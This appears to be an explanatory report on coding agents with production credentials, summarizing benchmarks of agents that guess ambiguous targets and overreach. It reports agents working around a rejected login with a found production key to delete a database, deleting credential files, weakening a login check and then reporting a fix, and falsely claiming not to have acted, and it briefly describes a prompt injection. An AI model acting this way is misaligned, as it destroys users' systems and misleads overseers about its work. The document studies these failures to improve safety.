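# Coding agents with production credentials: how routine tasks cause outages and data loss

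## Coding agents and access to live systems

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and call online services until it finishes a task. Developers use these agents to write code and, increasingly, to maintain running systems, with tasks such as deleting stale branches of code, rolling back a bad release or revoking someone's access. This maintenance involves access to production, the live system and data that customers depend on, where a wrong command can erase a database or take a service offline. This has happened at several companies during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists cases with agents from Replit, Google, Anthropic and Cursor.

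### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, a description of the available tools and a few facts about the computer, such as the current folder. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The turn ends when the model replies with a message instead. According to Bolin, a single turn could contain hundreds of calls.

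Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The developer specified none of these steps. Anthropic recommends delegating this way, and it is convenient, but each command depends on the output of the previous one, so the developer cannot know in advance which commands will run.

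The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. If a developer wrote "leave the customer table alone" in the first message, the model may no longer receive that instruction.

### Live systems and how they change

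Mistakes are easy to undo when an agent edits files on a laptop. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic notes that this does not reverse changes to databases, outside services or deployments, which are what operations work involves.

Most companies that run an online service test changes on a second copy of it, called staging, before applying them to the live version, called production. The two can look much alike from a command line, with the same tools and commands and similar names. Sometimes they differ only in the address and the credential, which is the key, token or login that lets its holder act on a system.

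Many teams also define their infrastructure in code. They describe servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool such as Terraform creates, changes or deletes the real resources to match the files. Deleting a few lines from a file can therefore delete a database, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything the tool manages.

A database migration is a script that changes how a database arranges its data, for example by splitting one table into two. If a migration drops a column, a second script can restore the column but not its data. A company can recover the data only from a backup, a separate copy that has to be recent, readable and out of reach of whatever destroyed the original.

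Teams sometimes declare a change freeze (or code freeze), a period when nobody may change a system, often around a launch or a busy season. After a failure, they write an incident review (or post-mortem) that explains what happened, why, and what will change.

### Permission settings

Before the harness runs a command it can stop and ask a person. How often it does so is a matter of configuration. Claude Code offers six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares by what runs without a question to the user:

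| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore the project and propose changes, without editing source files |
| Auto | Anything that an automatic safety check does not block |
| Don't ask | Only what the user allowed in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
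| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*; older releases started in Manual. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. Its default block list includes deployments and migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, `terraform destroy`, and the deletion of any data store that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. The same defaults let the agent read `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, and send those passwords to the services they belong to. Auto mode also encourages the model to continue without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic states that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. The block list does not show how often the classifier catches the actions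 it is meant to block.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex. The sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's machine can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, with no network access. A user can restrict Codex to reading files, or remove both the sandbox and the approvals, a setting that OpenAI nicknames `--yolo` and labels "not recommended".

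An approval prompt works only if the person reads it, whereas a sandbox with the network switched off stops a command from reaching a remote database even if no one is paying attention. The Codex sandbox covers the commands that its own shell tool runs, but Bolin points out that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services) fall outside it and have to enforce their own limits. The sandbox therefore does not protect a database that a company connects through such an add-on.

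### How an agent comes to hold credentials

Coding agents probably get production access most often by inheriting it from a developer, without anyone giving the agent a password. When a developer signs in to a cloud provider, the login stays valid on that computer, and an agent started there later acts with the developer's identity. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command its user could run.

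Coding agents get some of their access to live systems through environment variables, named values that a program passes on to every program it starts. Imperva's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?* describes how this happens at some companies that run Claude Code through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models. These companies store Amazon keys in the agent's settings so it can use Bedrock, and every command the agent runs then receives the same keys. If the keys give access to the whole Amazon account rather than only Bedrock, any of those commands can use that access. Imperva sells security products and has a reason to emphasize the risk, but passing on variables this way is standard behaviour on Unix-like systems and easy to check.

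An agent can also read a credential from a file. Projects accumulate `.env` files, configuration files and old scripts with keys in them, and a sandbox may not hide them. Under the default settings described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands could write only to the project folder but could read almost the entire computer, including keys that a developer had saved for another project.

The third possibility is to issue the agent its own credential for the task. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a way to do this for saving code to GitHub. The agent holds a limited credential that GitHub doesn't accept. A separate program checks that credential, confirms that the agent is sending code only to the correct branch, and only then attaches the real token. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts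 work.

In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) use the term "effective authority" for everything an agent can cause with the tools, credentials and network access it can reach, whatever the user asked for. An agent has excessive privilege when its effective authority goes beyond what the task needs. This seems to be a common starting condition. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents as often beginning with more authority than the task requires, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds that services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses.

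### From an instruction to an outage

In a hypothetical case, a developer at a small online shop asks an agent to "clean up the old database", but two databases fit that description. The developer means a leftover copy from last year that nobody uses. The other runs on outdated software and has "legacy" in its name, but the shop still uses it to process refunds.

The agent lists the databases and chooses the one called legacy. It tries to delete it with the staging login, but the server rejects the request. It then searches the project and finds a production key in a `.env` file, where a colleague had saved it for a reporting script. The key has full rights. The agent sends the delete command, and the harness runs it at once because the developer has switched confirmations off. The last backup is twenty hours old, and nobody has ever tried to restore from it. The agent accurately reports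 that it has cleaned up the old database.

The chain begins with an incomplete instruction. Ji and colleagues distinguish three things a request can leave open: the action, its object, and the environment in which it is carried out. The shop's developer left open all three. "Clean up" could mean delete, archive or remove old rows, "the old database" could refer to either of two databases, and the developer didn't specify staging or production. A colleague would probably have asked, but the agent guessed, and when it met an obstacle, it looked for a way around it. Either a guess or an obstacle can be enough to cause damage, so an agent with a clear target may still cause it while working around an error message.

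The next factor is the available credential. Without a production key within reach, the agent's wrong guess would have ended with the server rejecting a second request. The agent then issues a destructive command, which takes effect without passing an approval gate (a point where an action waits for a person or an independent check). The last factor is the lack of an easy recovery, which determines whether the company has lost an hour or a day of customer records.

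Fixing any one of these problems would have helped, but some fixes would have helped more than others. An agent without the credential cannot run the command. A confirmation prompt stops the command only if the developer notices which database the prompt names, and a clearer instruction works only if the agent follows it. A good backup does not stop the command, but it may reduce the damage to an inconvenience.

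Salomon and colleagues draw the related conclusion that the exposure comes from a combination of conditions. How serious a risk disabled approvals or a long-lived token poses depends on what else the agent can reach. Their position paper, from a security company, does not measure how common such combinations are. The reasoning still seems sound, and it explains why a team can use the same risky set-up for months without trouble, because most tasks never lead the agent to the production key.

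### Attacks, product defects and faulty code

Coding agents also fail when someone attacks them. The best-known method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a project file or the output of a tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) opens with an example in which a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent writes a value chosen by the attacker into the login code, which later lets the attacker forge logins.

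*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces both kinds of failure to agents using real authority based on model judgements "that may be wrong or manipulated". Narrower credentials would limit the damage in either case. Defences that look for hostile text would not help in the shop example, which contains none. Testing an agent's resistance to attackers would also reveal little about how it handles a vague request from its own user.

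Agents can also have ordinary software defects. A 2025 flaw in Claude Code's confirmation step received an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic patched it. Salomon and colleagues contrast this case with failures in which every component behaves as documented. In the shop, the agent, the harness and the database server all worked as designed, so there was no defect to patch.

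The last related problem is faulty code, where the boundary is less clear. OpenAI advises users to treat what Codex writes like any other pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before they accept it. If an agent writes a bad migration and people approve and deploy it, the resulting outage comes from an ordinary bug that got through review. If the agent runs the migration against production itself, nobody has the chance to catch the mistake first. Some set-ups fall in between. Anthropic explains that Claude Code in auto mode may by default push code to a project's main branch without asking. Many companies automatically deploy whatever reaches that branch, so the agent's push also changes production.

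## How agents act on ambiguous instructions

The shop developer's request to "clean up the old database" left unclear what to do, which database to do it to, and how far the consequences would reach. An agent can often work out some of this from the project. For example, an earlier script may show that the company uses "clean up" to mean archiving. The agent can often check the consequences too, because a database's address usually shows whether it is in staging or production.

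A missing target is harder to recover from. The project may list the databases, but it rarely shows which one the developer had in mind. The agent can't leave the target blank, because a delete command needs a name. If the agent supplies the wrong name, the command runs without an error, so the agent gets no sign of the mistake.

Ji and colleagues relate the three gaps to a standard model of access control from NIST, the US standards agency. In that model, a system checks four things before it permits a request: the requester, the action, the object and the environment. With a coding agent, the requester is always the authorized user, so the instruction can omit only the other three. Their example is PocketOS, a company whose production database an agent reportedly deleted in 2026 while working on a staging task.

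### The UnderSpecBench experiment

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a set of test tasks published in July 2026, to measure how agents handle each gap. It has 69 families of routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a staging release, removing an unused software package and silencing a known alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. The tasks that destroy data, for example, draw on the 2017 deletion of a production database at GitLab, a code-hosting company.

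For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit request by hand and derived 31 variations by substituting phrases. The wording of the action has four levels, from a complete statement to a request that omits the context and hints at a production setting. The target also has four levels, from a full and unique name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. Blast radius has two levels, with the request placing the operation on either a contained system or one that other people depend on. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family, and 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts across the 69 families.

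All 32 versions of a task had the same files, tools and correct outcome. Only the wording of the instruction changed, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording rather than from a harder problem. Each agent worked in an isolated container with confirmations switched off. It used real versions of light tools such as `git` and imitations of heavy services such as Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers.

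A script then compared the state of the system before and after the run, and checked the changes against a list of objects the agent should change and a list of objects it should leave alone. The agent's own account of its work had no effect on this score. The researchers used four terms for the results:

- **Safe success:** the agent performs the intended action on the intended object and nothing more.
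- **Wrong target:** the agent changes an object other than the intended one.
- **Overscope:** the agent goes beyond the authorized scope, for example by changing something that belongs to another team, or uses a broader or more destructive command than the task needs.
- **Overstep:** the run contains a wrong target, overscope or both.

Suppose a user wants to remove a branch called `login-test`. If the agent deletes `login-test-2`, it has hit the wrong target. If it force-deletes `login-test` when an ordinary delete would have been enough, it has hit the right target but exceeded the scope of the task. Every run in which the agent acted counts as either a safe success or an overstep.

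### Vague targets and wrong guesses

The table compares the clearest and the vaguest wording for each of the three gaps. The action rate is the share of all runs in which the agent acted. The other columns cover only the runs in which it acted.

| What the wording left open | Action rate | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (clear → vague) | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
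| Target (named → vague) | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius (contained → shared) | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Agents did far more damage when instructions were vague about the target than when they were vague about the action. Ji and colleagues describe logs in which agents picked a plausible target from the surrounding files and acted on it without confirming the choice.

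The test's design explains part of this drop. If a request fits several objects equally well, no agent can know which one the user means. With four equally likely candidates, a random choice would be wrong 75% of the time. The low rate of safe success shows how often guessing fails. The action rate, which shows how often the agents were willing to guess, fell by only about 11 percentage points between a fully named target and the vaguest description.

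In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) found that data-analysis agents made similar guesses. The researchers took 51 tasks in which an agent has to train a model to predict one column of a table. They renamed the correct column, added a decoy with the same spread of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39–63% of these tasks, compared with 50% expected by chance, and never pointed out the ambiguity. The output files were valid and the programs ran normally, so a user would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

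A vague reference may be more dangerous than a missing one. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from the instructions for long tasks. Replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice. This is weak evidence because they compared these methods on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, but it fits the shop example. "Delete the database" might have prompted a question, while "the old database" sounds like something the agent can find for itself.

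Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact resource, which they consider the easiest precaution for a user to take. They found, however, that even when the request fully named the target, agents still exceeded the permitted scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Some of those requests were vague about the action, but agents also do more than the task requires when the whole instruction is clear.

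### Blast radius and shared systems

The agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when the request described a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%), although a careful engineer would hesitate longer before changing a system that thousands of customers use. They refused in 1.0% of runs for shared systems and 0.5% for contained ones. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents respond to missing information but barely to the damage a command could do.

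This result warrants caution. Blast radius had only two levels, so the contrast was weaker than for the action or the target. Also, only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the test environment would have found the same files in both cases and might reasonably have trusted them over the description.

A separate experiment found much the same thing with stronger models. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one respect, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, so that an agent should complete one and stop or ask in the other. About half the pairs asked the agent to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest asked only for information. Agents were no more careful when the task involved a change. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those cases, compared with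 61.8% of the cases that asked only for information.

The kind of system affected the results much more than the request's description of it did. Ji and colleagues sorted their task families into nine groups by what the agent had to change. Overscope was lowest for managing issues and other project work, at 14.4% of runs, and stayed below 38% in all seven groups outside live operations. In the two live-operations groups, it reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe success in those two groups was only 16.6% and 12.6%, respectively.

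The researchers attribute this to shared controls. Deleting the wrong branch affects only that branch. Silencing an alert or changing how long a system keeps its logs usually means editing a rule, and one rule may cover many services, so an agent can start from the right alert and still silence others. This explanation seems plausible, but the tasks in each group also differ in other ways, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the type of system.

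The 77.2% figure is also uncertain because it comes from few task families. The paper's task list has seven families for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, but its discussion of limitations counts three. With either number, a few unusual tasks could change the result considerably. The general difference between live operations and the other groups is more reliable, since deployment and traffic control has eight families and differs in the same direction.

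### Differences between agents

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in Claude Code and in OpenCode, an open harness that works with models from different companies. They ran OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex harness and in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-v4 only in OpenCode. The share of runs that overstepped, among those in which the agent acted, can be calculated from the other columns.

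| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep among acted runs | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

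In the last row, Codex succeeded safely in 15.5% of all runs and overstepped in 32.6%, so it acted in 48.1%. It therefore overstepped in 67.8% of the runs in which it acted (32.6 ÷ 48.1). The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% "of runs" crossed a boundary, but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0–46.3%.

DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both safe success and oversteps because it acted far more often than the others. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks. When it acted, it was about as likely to overstep as Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. A company choosing between these two would be deciding how often the agent acts on a vague request, since neither was much better at acting correctly.

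### Limits of the benchmark

None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Switching off confirmations removed a protection that many companies use, so the results describe agents working alone and do not predict how often a supervised agent would cause an outage. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would give an agent more context than the test environments did. In a real company, for example, an agent might find a ticket or chat message that settles which database the user meant. The tests also used imitations of the services where overscope was most common.

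Each task has only one outcome scored as correct, so the script may occasionally mark down a sensible alternative. The benchmark counts a clarifying question as a run without action and does not test whether the agent would have acted correctly after an answer. The study also doesn't compare agents with human engineers, who sometimes delete the wrong thing too, so it can't show whether an agent is worse than the engineer who would otherwise have done the work.

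The paper's "under completion" column is best ignored. It should count runs in which the agent neither did the task nor crossed a boundary, so under the paper's own definitions it cannot overlap with runs in which the agent acted. But for Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode, the paper reports under completion in 69.2% of runs and action in 47.7%, which add up to more than 100%. The conclusions about guessing depend on the action, success and overstep rates, which are consistent with one another.

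### When agents ask instead of guessing

Agents in UnderSpecBench almost never refused outright. When they did not act, they asked a question, described what they would do, or sometimes ended without a useful message. The researchers used a language model to classify these endings, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with the model's label for 85.

Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became vaguer, but the pattern was less regular when the action was vague. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is unclear, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. When the purpose of the whole request is unclear, there may be no such specific question to ask. A larger blast radius is a reason for caution but does not point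 to a missing fact, and the same agent's rate of asking rose only from 42.0% to 47.1% as the blast radius increased.

The harness also affected how often Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question. It asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. The researchers suspect that Codex gives the model a clearer way to ask, but they did not test this by adding or removing a tool for asking questions. Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses.

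The paper recommends choosing a harness with a built-in way for the agent to ask questions, but its results only partly support this. Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, but it overstepped about as often (32.6% of runs against 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes (15.5% against 25.3%). The model apparently asked the extra questions in runs where it would have succeeded or stopped anyway, which doesn't help an operations team because a question is useful only in a run that would have gone wrong.

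How often an agent asks questions also depends on the type of task and the agent's instructions. Pu and colleagues gave five models a tool for questioning a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 73% of trials on short tasks with connected services but in only 11% on code repairs. GPT-5.2 used it in 97% and 81%, respectively. Asking less was not always a mistake, since without help from a user, Sonnet 4.5 solved more of the vague code repairs than any other model. An agent can often work out what a code repair needs from the code itself and get some feedback from the tests, but it has neither source of information when asked to delete one of two similar databases.

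In another experiment, Pu and colleagues changed only the description of the user. When the prompt described someone sitting beside the agent and waiting to answer, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials. When it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124, and the answers helped it less. Settings that encourage an agent to keep going, such as Claude Code's auto mode, could plausibly have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test them.

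These dependencies make it hard to describe any model as one that asks or one that guesses. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used vague office tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the earlier study, the same models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of trials on tasks from the same simulated company. The studies differed in their set-up and exact selection of tasks, and either difference could explain the gap. A company would need to test its own configuration before relying on an agent to ask.

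### Questions that come too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, the first question came on average 43% of the way through a session for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Sonnet 4.5. Waiting this long is harmless if the agent has only been reading files, but if the agent has already changed something, the answer may no longer help.

In a travel task that Liu and colleagues describe, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the customer without a seat. The researchers also found that in 115 runs, or 2.6% of the cases where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed it had not. In most failures, the agent either carried on or stopped without explaining why.

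An agent often can't ask all its questions before it begins, because many gaps in its instructions become visible only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could read only the task description. For maintenance work, this suggests letting the agent inspect the system with read-only commands and requiring it to settle any doubts before the first change.

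Trinh and colleagues also show that the problem was still large for strong models in early 2026. Four models solved 86.0–90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when the prompt contained all the information, but 5.3–39.3% when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. On programming tasks, their results fell from 67.3–84.7% to 1.3–9.4%. Strict scoring explains part of these drops, because an agent that missed one fact out of five failed the whole task. The share of missing facts that agents asked about is a fairer measure, and it was 23.5–36.2% on programming tasks.

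The two OpenAI models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A better tool for asking questions would probably not help a model that doesn't detect missing information. It might not help Claude much either, since Claude already had a tool for asking.

### Stronger models and better questions

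Newer models still have trouble deciding when to stop. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both the clear and unclear versions of a task correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On tasks with an ambiguous action, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 33.3%, and no model exceeded 53.3%. Each type of ambiguity had fewer than 40 pairs and each model tried them once, so small differences between models mean little. How well a model completed the clear version of a task barely predicted whether it would stop on the unclear one.

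The most recent evidence, from October 2026, is more encouraging but narrower in scope. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) adapted 100 commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork into software projects with incomplete requests. The agent could question a simulated client without limit before writing the software. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests in 6% of projects without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models in the study, reached 67% after asking questions.

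The agents in this study were explicitly told to clarify important details, and they could not begin building until they had finished doing so. The results show that current models can gain a lot from asking, but not that they would stop to ask on their own halfway through a maintenance job. Even after getting answers, agents misstated 2.8–6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

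Stoisser and colleagues found that agents prompted to ask questions asked about tasks that were already clear, while agents discouraged from asking guessed silently on ambiguous ones. No combination of model and prompt they tested avoided both problems. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, adds that unnecessary questions can waste the user's time and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

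Training may help agents ask useful questions without asking needless ones. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B, a comparatively small open model, for each question that uncovered a missing fact and penalized it for irrelevant or repeated ones. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more useful questions and solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training on database work also improved its questions in programming, and vice versa. The reward depended on a list of missing facts that people had prepared in advance. Such a list would be harder to produce for a live system where nobody knows all the relevant details.

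Evidence from everyday use is limited. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time and to seek approval before an action 11% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but simple requests can also be ambiguous, such as one to delete "the old database". Anthropic used Claude to classify the sessions and cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures also don't measure how often the agent carried out vague requests without asking.

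## Why agents do more than the task requires

An instruction can name the action and the target and still leave open what else the agent may do. Someone who asks a colleague to delete two temporary files doesn't also say to keep the payroll records. The agents in UnderSpecBench often exceeded the permitted scope even when the instruction fully named the target.

Overreach (going beyond what the user asked for or authorized on a harmless task) happens in two main ways. The agent may add work nobody requested, usually clean-up or repair. It may also work around an obstacle, such as a failing test or a missing password, instead of reporting it.

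In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, but one of the others, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the production credentials. The agent deleted all five. In another task, the agent had to fix a test that failed with an "unauthorized" error. It rewrote the login check to let everyone through, left a comment where the real check should go, and reported that it had found the cause and fixed it.

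The clean-up went wrong because the agent misjudged what was disposable. In the second case, the error message suggested that a protection was blocking the agent, but the agent treated the protection as the problem. The agent in the PocketOS deletion reportedly also worked around an obstacle.

### Stated and unstated limits

Qu and colleagues built Overeager-Gen, published in May 2026, to measure this behaviour. They used its 500 scenarios for about 7,500 runs with four harnesses and six models. Each scenario has an ordinary task that the agent can finish without overstepping, and traps such as a file that a careful agent would leave alone. A script checks the agent's commands, tool calls and the files before and after the run. It counts the run as overreach if the agent changed something outside the authorized scope or read a sensitive file without permission.

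While building the benchmark, the researchers noticed that their own prompts affected the result. Early versions included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, so they ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without that paragraph, keeping everything else identical.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with declared scope | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
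| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The increase from 0.0% to 17.1% corresponds to 13 of the 76 scenarios. Qu and colleagues conclude that declaring the limits changes the kind of task the agent faces. When the limits are in the prompt, the agent can compare each action with the text. Without them, it has to work out what the user would allow, and the agents sometimes failed to do so even when a file's contents should have made them careful. Developers could find the result encouraging, since the agents mostly obeyed written limits.

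The larger set of 500 scenarios provides much weaker evidence for this effect. In that set, the researchers varied the statement of scope together with four other features, such as the prompt's style and the number of distracting files. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overreached in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limit, 12.2% with a hint in a project file and 11.8% with an explicit statement of what was out of scope. The difference of 2.6 percentage points between the first and last rates is not statistically significant. The researchers chose the 76 paired scenarios by hand and describe the larger effect found there as an upper bound for especially sensitive tasks. The paired results were also unstable. In a second version of the paired set, MiniMax-M2.7's overreach rate without the declaration was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

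*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, overstates the evidence when it says out-of-scope actions occur at rates up to 17.1% under "realistic prompting". That figure rests on 13 runs with one model on selected tasks. Writing down the limits takes little effort and probably helps in some cases, but it is not dependable protection, because GLM-4.6 overreached in more than a tenth of the scenarios that stated them explicitly.

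### Differences between harnesses

The harness made a larger difference on the full set. The table shows the overreach rates of the three models that ran in all four harnesses, and the share of tasks each harness completed.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
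| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues classify OpenHands, an open harness, as one that asks the user before continuing, and the other three harnesses as permissive. They attribute OpenHands' low rates of overreach to this difference. OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, so doing less does not seem to explain its low rates.

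The explanation is doubtful, however, because the researchers had switched off OpenHands' confirmation prompts for the experiment. Something else in the harness, such as its built-in instructions or tools, may have limited the models' overreach. In one run with GLM-4.6, OpenHands deleted, without asking, a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" and a database script kept for legal compliance. When the researchers repeated the benchmark with a different random seed, OpenHands overreached in 20.0% of runs on clean-up tasks and Claude Code in 8.0%. With only 25 clean-up scenarios, neither figure is precise, but a low average rate doesn't mean an agent will rarely overreach on the tasks where deletion is most likely.

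The rates also combine trivial and serious actions. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overreached more than twice as often as GLM-4.6, but it set off 14 traps that the researchers rated critical, compared with 39 for GLM-4.6. Some of the counted actions were not overreach. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs, including 25 that the script had flagged, and their labels supported 19 of the flags. The false alarms all came from one type of scenario, in which the script's rule was faulty.

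### Provoked overreach

In a follow-up, *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the situations in which each agent was most likely to overreach. They tested four harnesses with five models, running each of the 20 combinations 500 times. Agents overreached in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands.

The one-in-five rate of overreach can't be assumed to hold for everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would set off a trap that a careful one would avoid. A request to rename a function, in a project with no passwords or valuable backups within the agent's reach, offers far fewer opportunities to do harm.

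SNARE groups its scenarios by the type of overreach and by how the user expresses permission. After each batch of runs, it re-estimates how often each group provokes overreach and gives more of the remaining runs to the groups with high estimates. It also adds text or files that nudge the agent towards overstepping. For these reasons, Qu and colleagues call their result an elicitation rate and warn against treating it as a measure of prevalence.

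Steering runs towards productive scenarios may have had only a small effect. SNARE reserved 360 of each combination's 500 runs for covering all 24 types of overreach, which left 140 to steer, and the rate of overreach did not rise as the runs progressed. Most of the gap between SNARE and everyday use therefore probably comes from the choice of scenarios, the added pressure and the scoring.

SNARE counts a run as overreach if the agent sets off a trap or if it adds or deletes a file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. A leftover temporary file can therefore count the same as a deleted backup. The benchmark also catches more serious behaviour. In one scenario, the user asked for a database migration script, and the agents copied a live production password into the file instead of referring to the password by name.

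SNARE reverses the earlier ranking of harnesses. OpenHands had the highest average overreach rate, at 36.2%, while the other three ranged from 11.2% to 16.1%. For Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, the rate was 1.1% in Overeager-Gen and 42.8% in SNARE. SNARE's broader scoring could explain part of this if OpenHands tends to leave extra files behind, but SNARE does not report the two kinds of violation separately. The studies also used different scenarios and, in some cases, different model versions. Both found that the harness affected overreach more than the model did, but their conflicting rankings give a company little reason to choose one harness over another.

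### Overreach in real sessions

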